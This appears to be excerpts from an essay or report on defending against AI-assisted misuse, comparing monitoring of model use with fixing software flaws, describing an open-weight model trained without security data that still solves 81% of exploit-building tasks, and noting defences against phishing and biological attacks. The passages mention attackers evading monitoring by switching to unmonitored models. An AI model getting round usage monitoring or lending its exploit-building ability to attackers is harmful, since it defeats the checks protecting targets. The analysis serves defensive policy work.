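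Suppose 1,000 people attempt a break-in, 400 of them using monitored models, and monitoring stops 90% of those 400. That leaves 640 attempts, or 820 if half of the people stopped switch to an unmonitored model. If the targets instead fix weaknesses that 80% of the attempts rely on, only 200 can succeed, even with no monitoring. With both measures, the number falls to 164. The real benefit of the fixes would be smaller, because attackers could switch to other weaknesses. Monitoring can also identify the offender and warn other targets, which a fix cannot do.

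Developers of open-weight models can try to limit a model's abilities before releasing it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot removed security-related data from the model's training but kept general programming tasks. On the company's own test of building attacks on recently disclosed software flaws, a version trained with that data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the released model solved 81%. Maier calls this a rare and useful comparison, but notes that 81% is still high for a model anyone can download. If successes on different flaws were independent, an attacker with two suitable flaws to try would succeed at least once 96% of the time.

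Some misuse involves no software flaw. The hospital scheme works by deceiving people, which no software update can prevent. Requiring a physical security key at login would still make the stolen passwords less useful, no matter who wrote the emails or which model they used. Someone planning a biological attack with an open-weight model doesn't need to break into a computer system, so the remaining defences are those that apply to the physical work, such as control of the materials.
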